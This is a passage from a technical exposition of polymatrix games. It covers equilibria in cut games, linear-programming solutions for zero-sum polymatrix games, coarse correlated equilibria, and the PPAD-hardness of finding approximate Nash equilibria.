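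The cut game avoids this problem if its weights are not negative. A player who earns less than half the total weight on their edges could earn more than half by changing sides. So in equilibrium every player earns at least half of the most they could get, and the price of anarchy is at most 2.

Players with private colours could escape by switching together. A $k$-equilibrium is a profile from which no group of up to $k$ players can switch together so that all of them gain. Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues prove that, for $k \ge 2$, the price of anarchy for such equilibria lies between

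$$\frac{2(n-1)}{k-1} - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2(n-1)}{k-1}.$$

With ten players, it is 17 or 18 if only pairs can coordinate, and 5 to 6 if groups of four can. If all players can coordinate, it is exactly 2.

The upper bound of 2 has a short proof. Let $s$ be a profile that no group of players can leave with every member gaining, and let $s^*$ be a profile with the highest total payoff. If everyone moved from $s$ to $s^*$, at least one player would not gain, so that player earns at least as much in $s$ as in $s^*$. By the same argument, at least one of the remaining players earns at least as much in $s$ as $s^*$ would pay that player on edges to the others who remain. Repeating this until nobody is left counts each edge payoff in $s^*$ once. The total payoff in $s$ is therefore at least the sum of those edge payoffs, which is half the total payoff in $s^*$.

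However, these more robust equilibria may not exist. Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues prove that there is always a profile from which no pair of players wants to switch, but they also construct a game with ten players and four colours in which, from every profile, some group of at most three players can gain by switching. When edges can have different weights, Rahn and Schäfer find that there may not even be a profile from which no pair wants to switch.

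Computing more than one equilibrium can also be difficult. *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (2025) proves that finding several locally maximal cuts is NP-hard. For one family of two-action games, *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games* (2023) gives a polynomial-time method that finds the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff by converting the task into a minimum-cut problem.

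A coordinator can also help by fixing some players' actions. Rahn and Schäfer prove that if payoffs are nonnegative and the coordinator makes $k$ suitably chosen players out of $n$ follow a good profile, any equilibrium among the others has at least $k/n$ of that profile's total payoff. Fixing 20 players out of 100 guarantees at least a fifth of that total. They also show that no rule for dividing each edge's payoff unequally between its two players reduces the price of anarchy in general.

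## What changes when all payoffs sum to zero?

Zero-sum games may have no pure equilibrium, as matching pennies shows, but a mixed equilibrium is easy to compute. When all edges are coordination edges, by contrast, a pure equilibrium always exists but can be hard to find.

In 1928, von Neumann proved that each player in a two-player zero-sum game has a mixed strategy that guarantees a certain expected payoff whatever the opponent does, and that two such strategies form an equilibrium. Linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, finds such strategies in polynomial time.

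A polymatrix game is zero-sum if the payoffs of all its players add up to zero in every profile:

$$\sum_i p_i(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every profile } s.$$

Cai and colleagues describe such a game as a closed system, because payoffs can move between players but cannot enter or leave.

With three or more players, the zero-sum condition helps little unless payoffs are pairwise. As Cai and Daskalakis point out, any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who makes no decisions and receives whatever brings the total to zero. An efficient method for all three-player zero-sum games would therefore also solve every two-player game. The resulting three-player game is generally not polymatrix, because the third player's payoff depends on the combination of the other two players' actions.

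### A property of the whole game

A polymatrix game is zero-sum if every edge is a zero-sum game, but it can also be zero-sum when the edges are not. The game of inspectors and evaders is an example. Suppose inspector 1 is responsible for exits 1 and 2, and inspector 2 for exits 3, 4 and 5. Each inspector checks one of their own exits, and one evader chooses any of the five. If an inspector checks the evader's exit, that inspector earns 1. Otherwise the evader earns 1 on the edge with the inspector responsible for that exit.

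The total payoff across the whole game is always 1, but neither edge has a constant total. The payoffs on the edge between the evader and inspector 1, for example, sum to 1 if the evader chooses exit 1 or 2, and to 0 otherwise. With more evaders, the game's total payoff equals the number of evaders.

If the payoffs always sum to the same constant, we can subtract that constant from any one player's payoff. This makes the total zero without changing that player's incentives, so the results below also hold for constant-sum polymatrix games.

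### Earlier methods

Bregman and Fokin already covered games that are zero-sum only as a whole in their papers of 1987 and 1998. They found equilibria with linear programs, but the number of variables and constraints grew exponentially with the size of the game, so they used a version of the simplex method that adds variables only as needed. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou judged that this was not a polynomial-time algorithm, though they believed that more elaborate techniques could make it one.

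Von Neumann's approach still works when the interaction graph is a star. The player in the middle assumes that each neighbour will do as much damage as possible on their shared edge, and chooses the mixed strategy with the best total under that assumption. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou show that this approach can fail in a triangle. Suppose player $u$ plays matching pennies with both $v$ and $w$, while $v$ and $w$ play each other for much higher stakes in a game that rewards $v$ for playing heads. Because of those stakes, $v$ ignores $u$, so $u$ can exploit $v$ and earn a positive payoff. A worst-case calculation would miss this because it assumes that $v$ cares only about hurting $u$.

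A solution published in 2009 covers any graph with zero-sum edges. Two representatives replace the $n$ players, and each picks one original player and one of that player's actions. Their choices of player also serve as moves in a high-stakes, generalised form of rock-paper-scissors, which forces each representative to represent all $n$ players about equally often. The result is a two-player zero-sum game. Solving it with a linear program gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game, and a second linear program makes it exact.

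Ilan Adler pointed out that the side game was unnecessary, because a linear program can require equal weights. Cai and Daskalakis then extended the approach to all zero-sum polymatrix games. Ozan Candogan noticed that their linear program becomes very simple when written in terms of the original players' payoffs.

### The linear program

The program chooses a mixed strategy $x_i$ and a number $w_i$ for each player:

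$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \sum_i w_i \\
\text{subject to} \quad & w_i \ge p_i(s_i, x_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } s_i.
\end{aligned}$$

The constraints are linear because each action's expected payoff is linear in the other players' probabilities. With a hundred players and two actions each, the program has 300 variables and 200 of these inequalities, plus the constraints that each player's probabilities be non-negative and add up to 1.

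Cai and colleagues prove that the solutions of this program are exactly the Nash equilibria. For a given profile $x$, the smallest permitted $w_i$ is player $i$'s best-response payoff. The sum of these payoffs, minus what the players actually earn, is the total regret. In most games the players' actual earnings involve products of probabilities, which a linear program cannot contain. In a zero-sum game the actual earnings add up to zero, so the program minimises total regret.

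The full proof starts from a chain of inequalities that holds whenever $x$ and $w$ satisfy the constraints:

$$\sum_i w_i \;\ge\; \sum_i \max_{s_i} p_i(s_i, x_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i(x) \;=\; 0.$$

The minimum is therefore at least zero. By Nash's theorem, the game has an equilibrium. If we set each $w_i$ to player $i$'s payoff there, the constraints hold and the sum is zero. So the minimum is exactly zero, and every equilibrium attains it. Conversely, at any optimal solution the sum is zero, so both inequalities are equalities. No player's best-response payoff is below their actual payoff, so if the totals are equal, the two payoffs are equal for each player, and $x$ is an equilibrium.

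This explains why these games are easier to solve than the ones that require Lemke's algorithm. In those games, the only non-linear condition was that each action have either zero probability or zero shortfall. The products of probabilities and shortfalls add up to $\sum_i w_i - \sum_i p_i(x)$, and in a zero-sum game the second sum is zero. The non-linear condition then becomes the linear equation $\sum_i w_i = 0$.

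A small example from Cai and colleagues can be solved by hand. Three players, A, B and C, form a chain in that order. A can only play heads, while B and C choose heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if their choices match and loses 1 to B otherwise. B wins 1 from C if their choices match and loses 1 to C otherwise. Let $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that B and C play tails.

| Player | Expected payoff from heads | Expected payoff from tails | Smallest permitted $w_i$ |
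|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 - 2b$ | – | $1 - 2b$ |
| B | $-2c$ | $2c$ | $2c$ |
| C | $2b - 1$ | $1 - 2b$ | $\lvert 2b - 1 \rvert$ |

If $b$ is at least 1/2, the entries for A and C cancel and the sum is $2c$. If $b$ is smaller, those two entries add up to $2(1-2b)$, which is positive. The sum is therefore zero exactly when $c = 0$ and $b \ge 1/2$. In every equilibrium, C always plays heads, and B plays tails at least half the time.

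### A proof without Nash's theorem

The proof above uses Nash's theorem only to show that the minimum is at most zero. Cai and colleagues remark that it would be surprising if a fact about a linear program needed such a powerful theorem, and they give a second proof that uses only linear programming duality.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program built from the same numbers. Whenever a minimisation program has an optimal solution, its dual is a maximisation program with the same optimal value. To write the dual here, let $R$ be the large matrix of partial payoffs from the first section, so that $Rx$ lists what every action earns. The dual chooses a mixed strategy $z_j$ and a number $v_j$ for each player:

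$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & \sum_j v_j \\
\text{subject to} \quad & v_j \le (R^{\mathsf T} z)_{j:r} \quad \text{for every player } j \text{ and action } r.
\end{aligned}$$

The entry $(R^{\mathsf T} z)_{j:r}$ is the total that $j$'s neighbours earn from their edges with $j$ when $j$ plays $r$. The largest permitted $v_j$ is the smallest of these totals, which is no more than their average under $z_j$. Hence

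$$\sum_j v_j \;\le\; \sum_j \min_r (R^{\mathsf T} z)_{j:r} \;\le\; z^{\mathsf T} R^{\mathsf T} z \;=\; 0.$$

The last expression is the sum of all players' payoffs at $z$, so it is zero. The dual's value is therefore at most zero. The original program has an optimal solution because some $x$ and $w$ satisfy its constraints and its objective cannot fall below zero. Its minimum equals the dual's maximum, so both are zero. By the earlier argument, any optimal solution is an equilibrium, which proves that an equilibrium exists without using a fixed-point theorem.

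The dual solution $z$ is also an equilibrium. Player $j$'s action affects only the payoffs on $j$'s edges, and the total payoff is fixed, so an action that minimises what the neighbours earn from $j$ also maximises what $j$ earns.

The solutions of a linear program form a convex set, so averaging each player's probabilities across two equilibria of a zero-sum polymatrix game gives another equilibrium. The game with A, B and C in the first section lacks this property, since its equilibria form five separate pieces. An approximate solution of the program is also useful. If the current sum of the $w_i$ is 0.01, the players' regrets add up to at most 0.01, so no player could gain more than that by switching.

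### Correlated plans

Players sometimes coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light. A joint plan is then a probability distribution $z$ over whole profiles. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by committing to a fixed action $t$ in advance while the others follow the plan:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[p_i(s)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[p_i(t, s_{-i})\big] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } t.$$

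In many games, such plans allow behaviour that independent players cannot reproduce, but this is not true of zero-sum polymatrix games. Cai and colleagues prove that if each player in these games keeps only their own marginal probabilities $x_i$ from the plan and randomises independently, the result is always a Nash equilibrium.

Let $w_i$ be player $i$'s expected payoff under the plan. Then

$$w_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[p_i(t, s_{-i})\big] \;=\; p_i(t, x_{-i}).$$

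The inequality is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. The equality relies on pairwise payoffs, which make a fixed action's expected payoff depend only on the other players' marginal probabilities. So $x$ and $w$ satisfy the constraints of the linear program. Because the payoffs sum to zero in every profile, the $w_i$ do too, which makes $x$ and $w$ an optimal solution and $x$ an equilibrium. Each player also earns the same on average under $x$ as under the plan, since $w_i = p_i(x)$ at any optimal solution.

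Without pairwise payoffs, a coarse correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game can stop being an equilibrium when the players randomise independently with the same probabilities. Suppose B and C each earn 2 if both play 0, 1 if both play 1, and nothing if they differ. A third player, A, makes no decisions and pays whatever B and C earn, so the game is zero-sum. If a fair coin tells B and C to play both 0 or both 1, each expects 1.5. Committing to action 0 would earn only 1, and committing to action 1 only 0.5, so the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If B and C instead toss separate coins, each expects 0.75 and would do better by always playing 0, which earns 1. A pays 3 on average under the plan but only 1.5 when B and C randomise independently, whereas with pairwise payoffs these two amounts would be equal.

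The theorem also has an approximate version. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows that if no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by leaving the plan for a fixed action, the marginals form an $n\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Raising every $w_i$ by $\varepsilon$ makes the constraints hold again, so the total regret is at most $n\varepsilon$, and in the worst case one player has all of it. For two players this gives $2\varepsilon$, the bound in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023).

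The theorem matters for players who learn by repeated play because many learning methods lead only to coarse correlated equilibria. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) proves a version for certain sequential games.

### What is lost with more than two players

Cai and colleagues quote Robert Aumann's description of two-player zero-sum games as an area "where a fairly sharp, unique prediction is made". Three properties make the prediction sharp. A player earns the same payoff, called the player's value, in every equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies are max-min strategies, which maximise the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Equilibria are exchangeable, so if each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. All three properties can fail in zero-sum polymatrix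 games.

The chain has no unique values, because the players' payoffs can differ between equilibria. If B always plays tails, A, B and C earn $-1$, 0 and 1. If B plays heads and tails equally often, they all earn 0. Both are equilibria. In general, if B plays tails with probability $b$, A earns $1-2b$ and C earns $2b-1$. B always earns 0, so B has no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another, but B's choice determines how much passes from A to C.

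Cai and Daskalakis note that values are unique if the game is non-degenerate, which rules out coincidental ties like B's. But a small change in the stakes can still change the values a lot. If A and B play for 1.1 instead of 1, B must play tails, and C earns 1. If they play for 0.9, then in the only equilibrium B plays tails half of the time, C plays tails with probability 0.05, and C earns 0. Someone who knows the stakes only to within 10% can't predict C's payoff, even though C's edge is the same in both cases.

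The chain also shows that an equilibrium strategy need not be a max-min strategy. C can guarantee an average of 0 by playing heads and tails equally often, and no other strategy guarantees as much. But B would then earn 1 from tails and $-1$ from heads, so B would play tails. C would do better by always playing heads in response, so no equilibrium contains C's max-min strategy. In every equilibrium, C risks losing 1 if B unexpectedly plays heads, and B would lose nothing by doing so.

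MacQueen and Wright give an example in which a player loses more than this. They study self-play, in which a program learns by playing copies of itself and then faces new opponents, so they ask how badly an equilibrium strategy can do when the other players change their behaviour. In their game, player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. An attack on player 0 wins 1 unit from player 0 unless player 0 defends. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 wins 1 unit from player 2, and the same holds with their roles swapped.

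In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other, and everyone earns 0. If player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, it would gain 1 from player 0 but lose 1 to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, each gains 1 and player 0 loses 2. Defending would have guaranteed player 0 a payoff of 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff, because the only opponent is already doing as much damage as possible.

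Exchangeability fails in a triangle of matching-pennies games. A wins 1 from B if they match, B wins 1 from C if they match, and C wins 1 from A if they match. If a pair differs, the other player wins 1 instead. All three playing heads is an equilibrium, because everyone earns $1 - 1 = 0$ and nobody gains by switching. All three playing tails is an equilibrium for the same reason. But if A plays tails from the second equilibrium while B and C play heads from the first, C loses to both neighbours and earns $-2$. C would earn 2 by switching to tails, so this combination is not an equilibrium.

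The linear program reveals all the equilibria of this game. Let $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be the probability of heads minus the probability of tails for A, B and C. A expects $\beta - \gamma$ from heads and $\gamma - \beta$ from tails, and the others' payoffs follow the same pattern, so the sum of the smallest permitted $w_i$ is

$$|\beta - \gamma| + |\gamma - \alpha| + |\alpha - \beta|.$$

This is zero exactly when all three players use the same mixed strategy. That can be any mixed strategy, so looking at one player alone doesn't rule any out. The set of equilibria is convex, as it must be, but the players have to choose the same equilibrium, which is never necessary in a two-player zero-sum game.

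### Rewriting the edges

Cai and Daskalakis showed that any zero-sum polymatrix game can be rewritten so that the two payoffs on each edge add up to a constant, without changing any player's total payoff in any profile. Zero-sum polymatrix games are therefore no broader a class than games with constant-sum edges, although the inspectors' game had seemed to show that they were.

Call one action of each player "action 1". The new partial payoffs are

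$$\hat a^{ij}(r, s) = a^{ij}(1, s) + a^{ji}(s, 1) - a^{ji}(s, r).$$

The reason that this works is a lemma about the edge totals $T^{ij}(r,s) = a^{ij}(r,s) + a^{ji}(s,r)$. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, every edge satisfies

$$T^{ij}(1,1) + T^{ij}(r,s) = T^{ij}(1,s) + T^{ij}(r,1).$$

The proof fixes the actions of everyone except $i$ and $j$. The game's total payoff is then the sum of $T^{ij}$, a term that depends only on $i$'s action, a term that depends only on $j$'s, and a constant. This total is always zero, so its cross-difference with respect to the actions of $i$ and $j$ is also zero. The last three terms each have zero cross-difference, so the cross-difference of $T^{ij}$ must be zero as well.

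The first two terms in the formula for $\hat a^{ij}$ add up to $T^{ij}(1,s)$. The total of the new edge is therefore $T^{ij}(1,s) + T^{ij}(r,1) - T^{ij}(r,s)$, which by the lemma equals the constant $T^{ij}(1,1)$. The lemma also lets us write the new payoff as

$$\hat a^{ij}(r,s) = a^{ij}(r,s) - \big[\,T^{ij}(r,1) - T^{ij}(1,1)\,\big].$$

On each edge, player $i$ gives up the amount by which playing $r$ instead of 1 raises the edge's total. These amounts add up to zero over $i$'s edges because, if everyone else plays 1 and $i$ moves from 1 to $r$, only the totals of $i$'s edges change and the game's total stays the same. The rewriting therefore only shifts payoffs between a player's edges, which is the one kind of change that the pairwise form always permits.

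In the inspectors' game, action 1 means exit 1 for the evader and inspector 1, and exit 3 for inspector 2. Each cell below gives the evader's payoff on an edge, followed by the inspector's.

| Evader's exit | Caught? | Old edge with inspector 1 | Old edge with inspector 2 | New edge with inspector 1 | New edge with inspector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
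| 1 or 2 | Yes | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | No | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | Yes | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |

The payoffs on the new edge with inspector 1 always sum to 1, and those on the new edge with inspector 2 always sum to 0. In effect, the evader now starts with 1 unit and gives it to whichever inspector catches them. If we also subtract half of each edge's constant from both of its players' payoffs, every edge becomes zero-sum and nobody's incentives change. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's result for zero-sum edges then applies to the whole class.

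### Recognising a zero-sum polymatrix game

The definition refers to every profile, but Cai and colleagues avoid checking them all. For each player and each pair of actions, they compute the most that the game's total payoff could rise if the player switched from one action to the other. The total is constant exactly when this largest rise is always zero. Finding it is a linear program over the other players' mixed strategies, which is easy to solve because each neighbour contributes separately to the rise. We can pick the action for each neighbour that contributes most and add up the results. If the total is constant, its value in any single profile shows whether it is zero.

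The lemma's equation is not a sufficient test on its own. Cai and colleagues give this two-player game as a counterexample, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0, 0 | −3, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The totals are 0, −3, 3 and 0, which satisfy the equation because $0 + 0 = -3 + 3$. But the row player's switch from A to B raises the total by 3, so the amounts that the rewriting takes from the row player do not add up to zero, and the rewriting would change that player's payoffs.

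The test is complete once we check that the equation holds on every edge and that these amounts add up to zero for every player. For ten players with two actions each and an edge between every pair, the test takes 45 equations for the edges, ten for the players, and one to check that the constant is zero, compared with 1,024 equations if we checked every profile.

A game that satisfies only the lemma's equation still has the incentives of a zero-sum game. The equation lets us split each edge total into a part that depends on $i$'s action and a part that depends on $j$'s. Subtracting the first part from $j$'s payoff and the second from $i$'s makes the edge zero-sum without changing incentives, because neither player can affect the part subtracted from their own payoff. In the table, the row player's payoffs become 0 and 0 in the first row and 1 and 3 in the second, and the column player's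 become the negatives of these. The linear program can therefore find the equilibria of such games too.

The rewriting also works when players measure their payoffs in different units. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) extends it to games in which the payoffs sum to zero after each player's payoff is multiplied by a positive weight of their own. Each player's weight must be the same on all their edges. If it can vary from edge to edge, finding an equilibrium becomes as hard as in general polymatrix games.

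## Why is finding an equilibrium hard in general?

Linear programming quickly finds an equilibrium of any zero-sum polymatrix game. For polymatrix games in general, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm, and most experts doubt that one exists. The problem is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. It remains PPAD-complete when each player has only two actions and three neighbours, and even when only a fairly rough approximation is required.

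### Why NP-hardness is the wrong notion

Deciding whether a polymatrix game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, and the proof relies on the fact that some games have none. Every polymatrix game has a mixed equilibrium, so we can't encode the answer to another yes-or-no problem in whether one exists.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, explain why finding a Nash equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard. Suppose we could turn any logical formula into a game whose equilibria all reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. A satisfiable formula already has a short proof that it is satisfiable, which is an assignment that makes it true. An unsatisfiable formula would now have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, because anyone could check an equilibrium of its game. NP would then equal coNP, which most computer scientists think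 is false.

Researchers classify problems that always have a solution by the argument that guarantees one. For PLS, which includes finding a pure equilibrium when every edge is a coordination game, the argument is that a series of improvements must stop. For PPAD, it is that a line with a beginning must also have an end.

### Following a line

The standard PPAD problem is End of the Line. Its nodes are all the strings of $n$ bits, and two short programs, $S$ and $P$, compute a candidate successor and predecessor for each node. An arrow leads from $x$ to $y$ if $S(x) = y$ and $P(y) = x$. Each node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The string of all zeros begins a line. The task is to find any other node where a line begins or ends.

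With three bits, the arrows might look like this:

- 000 → 101 → 011 → 110
- 001 → 111
- 010 → 100 → 010

The possible answers are 110, 001 and 111. With 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ nodes, and the line from the zero string might pass through a large share of them. Yet the input is only the two programs, which can be short. A fast algorithm would have to find a shortcut by analyzing the programs, and nobody knows how to do that in general.

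PPAD contains every search problem that we can convert into End of the Line in polynomial time, provided that a solution always exists and is easy to check. The pivoting methods above suggest why finding an equilibrium belongs in PPAD, since each corner on their paths has at most two exits and the neighbouring corners are easy to compute. Daskalakis and colleagues use the path of a related algorithm, by van der Laan and Talman, to prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD.

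PPAD-completeness is strong evidence of difficulty, but it doesn't prove that fast algorithms are impossible. Approximating a Brouwer fixed point, a point that a continuous function maps to itself, is also PPAD-complete. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that an algorithm that can only evaluate the function at points it chooses may need exponentially many steps.

The difficulty also bears on whether equilibrium is a good prediction of behaviour. As Daskalakis and colleagues put it, "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." But the difficulty is for the worst case, and Lemke's algorithm does well on many games that arise in applications.

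### How a game can compute

To prove that finding an equilibrium of a polymatrix game is hard, we build games whose equilibria carry out a computation. A player with actions 0 and 1 can represent any number between 0 and 1 as the probability of playing 1. A gadget is a small group of players whose payoffs force an output player's number to depend on the numbers of some input players. The input players earn nothing from the gadget, so it doesn't affect their choices.

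One gadget by Daskalakis and colleagues multiplies a number by a constant $\alpha$. It has an input player U, a helper W and an output player V:

- W earns $\alpha$ from action 0 if U plays 1, and 1 from action 1 if V plays 1.
- V earns 1 for playing differently from W.

Let $u$ and $v$ be the probabilities that U and V play 1. W expects $\alpha u$ from action 0 and $v$ from action 1. Suppose $\alpha = 1/2$ and $u = 0.6$. If $v$ were above 0.3, W would play 1, so V would play 0 and $v$ would be 0. If $v$ were below 0.3, W would play 0, so V would play 1 and $v$ would be 1. So $v$ must be 0.3 in equilibrium.

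With two input players, the same design adds their numbers, up to a maximum of 1. If W loses instead of gaining when the second input player plays 1, the gadget subtracts. Daskalakis and colleagues also use a gadget that multiplies two stored numbers, in which W gets a bonus only if both input players play 1. That payoff fails the cross-difference test, so the gadget is not polymatrix. No polymatrix gadget can multiply two numbers, because a game containing one could force a player's number to satisfy $x^2 = 1/2$. No fraction satisfies that equation, but every polymatrix game has an equilibrium in which all the probabilities are fractions.

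Comparing two numbers takes only one extra player. Playing 1 earns this player 1 if the first input player plays 1, and playing 0 earns 1 if the second input player plays 1. The extra player therefore chooses 1 if the first number is larger and 0 if the second is larger, but can do anything if they are equal. Daskalakis and colleagues call such a comparator "brittle". No comparator can have a definite answer for ties. Suppose one produced 1 when $x \ge 1/2$ and 0 otherwise, and the player who stores $x$ earned 1 for differing from the output. If the output were 1, that player would choose 0, which would change the output to 0. The player would then choose 1, which would change the output back to 1. The game would have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem.

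### A NOT gate in full

A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In the version by Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, the output player V earns 1 for differing from the input player U, who earns nothing. V's payoffs are:

| | U plays 0 | U plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **V plays 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **V plays 1** | 1 | 0 |

If U plays 1 with probability $u$, V's expected payoff is $u$ from action 0 and $1-u$ from action 1. When $u = 0.1$, these payoffs are 0.1 and 0.9, so V plays 1 in equilibrium. V also plays 1 for any other $u$ below 1/2, and plays 0 for any $u$ above 1/2, so the gate turns a slightly noisy input into an exact 0 or 1. If $u$ is exactly 1/2, V can play either action or any mix of the two.

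Three NOT gates in a ring have no consistent assignment of 0s and 1s. In the corresponding game, each player wants to differ from the player before it, and the only equilibrium is for all three to play 0 and 1 with equal probability.

Approximate equilibria allow some mistakes. If U always plays 0, V's action 0 earns 1 less than action 1, so V cannot use action 0 in an ε-well-supported equilibrium with ε below 1. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, V can still play action 0 with probability up to ε, because V's regret is the probability of the wrong action times the advantage of the right one, and this product can be at most ε.

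Suppose ε is 0.05 and U is meant to play 0 but plays 1 with probability 0.3. The table shows the worst case at each step in a chain of NOT gates.

| Gate | Input's probability of error | Advantage of the right output | Output's largest probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.867 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.885 | 0.057 |

An even number of NOT gates restores the original bit with less noise, but the worst-case error never falls below about 0.056. If ε is above 1/8, the worst-case error grows with each gate, and a long enough chain loses the bit.

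### From fixed points to two-player games

Daskalakis and colleagues combined gadgets like these into a game that solves End of the Line:

1. Draw the lines as thin paths inside a three-dimensional cube.
2. Define a function that moves each point of the cube slightly in one of four directions. Three of the directions surround the paths and the fourth fills the rest of the cube. All four meet only at the ends of lines, apart from the known beginning, so the movements can cancel out only there.
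3. Let the probabilities of three players represent a point in the cube.
4. Use gadgets to read the bits of the coordinates, run the programs $S$ and $P$, and work out the movement at that point.
5. Make the three players copy the coordinates of the moved point. In equilibrium the point stays where it is, so it reveals the end of a line.

Reading the bits requires comparisons, which are unreliable near the boundaries between small cells of the cube. The construction therefore averages the movement over many nearby points, most of which are far enough from a boundary.

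"The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium" proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for graphical games with at most three neighbours per player, and for ordinary games with three players. A few months after the proof began to circulate, Chen and Deng extended the result to two-player games, which surprised researchers who had expected that case to be easier.

The proofs for two players use a polymatrix game with a bipartite interaction graph as an intermediate step, meaning that the players form two groups with edges only between the groups. As in the zero-sum construction, two representatives play on behalf of all the players, but here each represents one group. A side game makes them pick every member of their group about equally often. Pairwise payoffs are essential because each representative plays for only one member at a time, so payoffs in the two-player game cannot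 depend on the combined actions of three of the original players.

This step makes errors matter more. If each group has 100 members, each opponent is in play about 1% of the time, so an advantage of 0.1 in the polymatrix game shrinks to about 0.001 in the two-player game, which needs a correspondingly smaller ε.

The original proof covered only exponentially small ε, because a three-dimensional cube must have tiny cells to contain exponentially many of them. Chen, Deng and Teng used a cube with $n$ dimensions, which has exponentially many cells even if each side has only a few divisions. They proved hardness when ε shrinks like one over a polynomial in the size of the game. So unless all of PPAD is easy, no algorithm for the problem runs in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$.

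### Hardness at a constant error

Even this left open whether a fixed error, such as 0.01, is easy to achieve. For two players, a PPAD-hardness proof is unlikely, because Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm in 2003, taking roughly $m^{\log m}$ time for $m$ actions. Rubinstein later showed that this running time is essentially the best possible if End of the Line takes close to exponential time. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude reported refutations of a similar hypothesis about the logic problem 3-SAT. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the reported savings in time are too small to contradict the hypothesis about End of the Line.

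No such algorithm is known for polymatrix games with many players. Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that, for some constant ε above zero, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete. This holds even if the interaction graph is bipartite and each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Three is the smallest possible limit, because Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg gave a polynomial-time algorithm for two-action games where each player has at most two neighbours.

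Rubinstein's proof uses generalized circuits, which Chen, Deng and Teng introduced. Each node holds a number between 0 and 1. The nine types of gate are constant, copy, scale, add, subtract, compare, AND, OR and NOT, and each gate only has to be accurate to within ε. The gates can form loops, so finding consistent values is a fixed-point problem.

The main obstacle is again the unreliable comparisons near cell boundaries. With many dimensions, a small region around a point contains too many sample points to average over. Chen, Deng and Teng sampled a polynomial number of points along a diagonal, but had to pack them so closely that ε became polynomially small. Rubinstein started from a function by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis that moves points the same way wherever two or more cell boundaries meet, so the circuit doesn't need to identify the cell there. Elsewhere, only one boundary can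 interfere, so a constant number of sample points is enough. The logical gates also round their results to 0 or 1 before adding new errors, so errors don't build up.

Polymatrix games therefore have no polynomial-time approximation scheme (a polynomial-time algorithm for every fixed ε) unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. The same is true of two-player Bayesian games with a constant number of actions, because each of the two groups of players can become the types of a single player. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, covered in the next section, is stronger still. Deng and colleagues note that an OpenAI preprint reports a proof of it.

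Rubinstein did not calculate ε, but it would be extremely small. Deligkas and colleagues point out that a fast algorithm for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ remained possible, and that this would be accurate enough for most practical purposes.

### Pure-Circuit

To obtain larger values of ε, Deligkas and colleagues replaced generalized circuits with a simpler problem called Pure-Circuit. Each node has the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ stands for any unusable value between 0 and 1. The circuit can contain loops, and each node is the output of exactly one gate.

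| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| NOT | 0 gives 1, and 1 gives 0 |
| AND | Two 1s give 1, and any 0 gives 0, even if the other input is ⊥ |
| OR | Two 0s give 0, and any 1 gives 1, even if the other input is ⊥ |
| PURIFY | One input and two outputs: 0 gives two 0s, 1 gives two 1s, and ⊥ gives at least one output that is 0 or 1 |

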